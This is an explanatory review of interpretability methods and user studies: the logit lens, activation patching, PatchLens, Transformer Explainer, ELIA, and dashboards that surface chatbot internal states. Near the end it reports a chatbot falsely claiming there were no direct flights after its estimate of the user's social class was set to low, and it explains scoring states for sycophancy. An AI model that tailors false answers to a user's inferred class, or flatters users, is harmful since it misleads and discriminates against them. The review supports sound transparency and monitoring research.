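A state, or activation, is the vector that a transformer holds for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens carries out this final step early, on a state from the middle of the model:

readout = softmax(W × normalised state)

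W is the model's own table for converting states into token scores. Normalising rescales the state as the model does before its final step. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), many studies have used the method to analyse what language models compute at intermediate steps.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an open model with 70 billion parameters, using the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the readout of the state for "Tower" has "France" as its top word and "Paris" as its third, so the state already holds information about where the tower is. But the readout doesn't show whether the model uses that information, because later layers may overwrite it. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top words.

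Activation patching tests what the model uses, by copying a state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and save its states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the state for the last fragment of "Colosseum" with the saved state for "Tower". Let the remaining layers run as usual.

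The model now answers "Paris", so the copied state was enough to change the answer, even though that state's own top word was "France". One patch doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same layer matters for other landmarks, so researchers repeat the test over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. If the answer had stayed "Rome", a researcher would have tried another layer or token, but a beginner couldn't have told whether the patch was in the wrong place, the prompt was badly chosen or the program was broken.

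### A workshop for philosophers

Before building their own software, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a code-based tutorial and then investigated a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting.

One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers. The student's prompt paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result is suggestive, but a single prompt can't show that the model associates women with cabin work. The student recognized this and was unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends" from the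 method.

Most of the students' difficulties were practical. They had to read code to ask even a simple question, and 10 of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heat maps, the usual way to display the results. One student generated more graphs than they could look at. The students also had trouble with the idea that a model predicts a next token at every position, not just at the end, and discussing it took up much of the session.

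After the workshop, some students felt better able to explain how a language model produces text and others felt less able. Those who lost confidence had started out the most confident, and one reported being "more aware of how confused I am". Lincroft and colleagues think these students had become better judges of what they knew, as people do when they try to explain how a zip works and find they can't. But the researchers did not test the students' understanding, so the workshop might just have confused them. Philosophy graduates at an AI summer school are also not typical lay users, since they are used to abstract argument and had chosen to be there.

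### Teaching how a transformer works

Another approach is to teach people how a language model works before they try to change it. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a website that runs GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model, in the visitor's browser. A diagram traces the text from tokens through the attention steps to the probabilities for the next token, and clicking on a part shows the arithmetic behind it. Visitors can type their own text and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens.

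The researchers compared the website with a blog post and a series of videos covering the same material. The 90 participants said they knew little about generative AI but wanted to learn. They studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory. People who had used the website got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group.

The video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the website's users did, but scored no better than the blog readers. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted that they "didn't really remember the details" in the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand something they can't recall. Using the interactive displays may have helped the website's users notice what they didn't know. These users scored comparatively low on the network that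 transforms each token's vector between attention steps, the one topic for which the website had no interactive display.

The result applies to people who pay attention, because the researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for failing easy questions about the material or spending too little time on it. They gave the quiz right after the session, so we don't know what participants remembered a week later.

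### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues then built PatchLens, a website that lets people run the logit lens and activation patching without writing code. It shows the readouts as a grid of words, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Clicking on a cell lists its top words, and dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's copies the state across. In guided activities, people start with prompts that the researchers know will work and then try their own.

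The researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. Most of them used generative AI several times a week. After the session, everyone took a 13-question test.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated ability to explain the topics (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
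| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mental demand, median (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble operating the website | 35% | 10% |

It is unclear from the study which website led to better scores. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so Transformer Explainer may have been much better or no better. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start. One question was unfair to the PatchLens group because all its answers referred to the model's "weights", a word their activities did not teach. Without that question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 correct answers to 0.91.

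The study compared only what the two groups knew at the end, so it does not show that they learned about equally. Both groups scored well above 3.25, the average expected from guessing on the four-option questions, but participants may have known many of the answers already. The researchers did not test anyone beforehand, and they had no comparison group that went without a website.

A larger study shows why experiments on teaching need a group that gets no teaching. For *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), Zhao, Michal and colleagues gave 605 people an interactive tutorial on an AI topic, a static version of it, or no tutorial, and tested them before and after. On how datasets shape AI systems, people who had no tutorial still improved from 46% to 58%. On language models, some scores fell in all three groups. Because they fell even among people who had no tutorial, the second set of questions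 may have been harder. Across all topics, the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for people's first scores.

PatchLens and Transformer Explainer differed most clearly in what people did with them and how hard people found them. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own. Transformer Explainer users ran 27, and 26 of those only added words to the website's default sentence. The design of PatchLens explains some of this difference, because it shows nothing until someone runs a prompt and its activities encourage people to write more. But its users also adapted the questions they had been taught. One activity shows that a model's only information about a user is what the prompt contains, by asking it for a favourite colour the user never mentioned. Three participants wrote their own versions of this question. One of them told the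 model they had given it their mother's name the day before, then asked it for the name.

Mental demand was the only experience rating that clearly differed between the groups. A median of 7 out of 10 is still high, and PatchLens scored 59.1 out of 100 for usability, well below the usual benchmark of 68. One user spent a long time on the dragging step and didn't think it had ever worked.

Users' comments suggest that much of the difficulty in understanding internal states comes from vocabulary. PatchLens teaches few terms beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", while Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and other terms, and its users complained about jargon far more often. This is evidence, though not strong, against the claim that internal details are inherently beyond non-experts. The comments were short answers to open questions, and people who learn fewer terms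 may complain less because they have met fewer difficult ideas.

PatchLens users may also have been less aware of what they didn't know. When self-ratings are converted to the test's scale, PatchLens users rated themselves above their actual accuracy on six of nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on only one. Lincroft and colleagues report this pattern but didn't test it statistically, and a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that someone expects to get half the answers right.

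### How models work, and why one answer came out

Twelve of the 13 questions in that test were about how language models work in general, such as why a model can take in only a limited amount of text. For the other, people had to pick out an example of generative AI. One of the twelve was about what people get when they ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The correct choice was newly generated text, not a record of the model's internal steps. Sarkar makes the same argument about self-explanations. In none of the questions did people see a prompt and its answer and have to say what inside the model had led to that answer.

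General knowledge of how a language model works is useful to non-experts, although it doesn't explain a particular answer. For example, someone who knows that a model produces false statements in the same way as true ones has a reason to check both.

The study's closest measure of whether people understood particular answers was a single self-rating. Before and after the session, people rated how far they agreed that they could explain why a model produced one response rather than another. More PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users raised their rating, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A stronger test would adapt forward simulation to the inside of a model by giving people two new prompts, asking which copied state would change the answer, and then running the patch.

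Activation patching is better suited to explaining a particular answer than many other methods are, because it compares two runs of the model. The Colosseum experiment, for example, identifies a state that makes the difference between "Rome" and "Paris". If a bank copied states between a language model's runs on a rejected applicant and an approved one, it might find the layer at which the decision changes. That would help an engineer but not tell the applicant what to do differently. Both techniques also work best when the answer is a single predictable word, so they would suit "approve" or "reject" better than a written assessment.

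### Written explanations of a model's circuits

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tried to make the workings behind particular answers readable. Their website, ELIA, analyses a language model's response to a prompt in three ways. One of their example prompts is "The capital of France is".

| Analysis | What the page shows | Result for this prompt |
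|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A heat map of how much each input token influenced each output token | "France" has the highest score |
| Function vectors | How closely the model's state resembles its average state on known kinds of task | Close to naming capitals and to supplying the next item in a series |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of the internal patterns active in each layer and their influence on one another | Grammar and country words in early layers, geographical knowledge in late ones |

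A second AI model, which can process images, receives each picture and a summary of the main figures, then writes a few paragraphs about the picture. This text serves the same purpose as the paragraphs that accompany ordinary score charts, but the pictures are much harder to read than the charts.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates. After using each page, the students answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Those new to language models got 95% right, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The researchers found no significant link between experience and score, and took this as a sign that the written explanations had helped close the gap between less and more experienced students.

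The scores don't support that conclusion. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, a test can't reveal much of a difference between groups, even if one exists. No one used ELIA without the text, so the same students might have done just as well from the pictures alone. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context. Even a computer science student who is new to language models usually has much more technical background than a bank customer.

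The students' ratings are more informative. They found the attribution heat map the hardest part to use, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, although it most resembles the highlighting that developers already show non-experts. They gave a three-dimensional map of task types the top median rating for clarity, so a display's closeness to the model's internals didn't make it unpopular. But a clarity rating doesn't show that students drew the right conclusions from a display.

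### Checking the text against the analysis

A reader of ELIA's text can't easily compare it with a graph of hundreds of connections, so the software does some of the checking. The model that wrote the text lists the claims it made. The software compares claims about figures with the data, and the same model judges whether vaguer claims are plausible. In total, 181 of 204 claims about attribution passed, along with 150 of 155 about function vectors and 297 of 308 about circuits. (The paper describes the circuit results as "uniformly perfect", but its own table gives 96% to 98%.)

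In a published example about the capital of France, the text said that the word "of" had helped connect "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model reached the right answer. The software marked this claim as verified because the word's average score, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08. A score above the threshold doesn't show that the word did what the text described.

Another claim was that high activity in the late layers suggested the model was confident in its answer. The claim passed the check because it agreed with a general principle that late layers combine information to produce the output. It would have passed for almost any prompt, so the check provides no evidence about this particular prompt.

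Eidt and Feldhus have better evidence for the circuits themselves. Switching off the internal patterns and connections that the analysis had picked out changed the probability of the model's answer much more than switching off random ones. Averaged attention weights haven't passed this kind of test. But even a faithful circuit can be a poor explanation if its labels are vague. "Country-related terms" and "geographical references" would fit a prompt about Italy equally well, so a reader can't learn from them why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome".

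### Showing users what a chatbot is doing

Chatbot users may not need to know how an answer was produced if a display can warn them about something important. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot's internal states to estimate what it had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social class. A panel beside the conversation showed the estimates and let users change them.

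When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A traveller who sees "low socioeconomic status" on the panel has a reason to doubt that answer, even without knowing how the software read the model's states. The 19 people who tried the panel appreciated it, and it helped them notice biased answers, but most had a background in science or technology.

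The same approach can track a chatbot's behaviour. For a trait such as sycophancy, researchers average the model's states when it has instructions to flatter and subtract the average when it has instructions to be honest. The difference is a direction, v. The score for a new state, a, is how far it lies along that direction:

score = (a · v) / (v · v)

The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the average state was (5, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for honest ones. Then v is (4, 0), and a new state of (2, 7) scores (2 × 4 + 7 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 0.5.

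*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a similar score with 80 people who wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Participants' predictions of the chatbot's behaviour differed from its internal scores on 11 of 15 traits, so they could have benefited from help. But those who saw the scores on a circular chart revised their instructions no more often than those who did not. They also trusted the chatbot more, which isn't clearly a good result. Some of the scores measured their traits poorly. The score for making things up, for example, was only weakly related to how strongly the researchers had asked for that behaviour.

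*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested improved internal scores with 246 people. They chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. Some saw a chart of the scores that changed after every message, some saw a fixed chart, and the rest saw only definitions of the traits. People with the changing chart gave ratings closest to the model's internal scores. The charts also made people less overconfident about predicting the chatbot.

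The improvement was modest, about a third of the typical spread between people, and the measurement favoured the charts because the researchers compared people's ratings with the same scores the charts displayed. Someone who remembered that the bar for "romantic" was long could give the expected rating without having noticed anything about the conversation. Comparing the ratings with independent judgements of the chatbot's replies would be a fairer test of whether the charts helped people understand its behaviour. To find out whether the charts help people act well, researchers would also have to check whether users reject flattering or harmful advice more often when the chart flags it.
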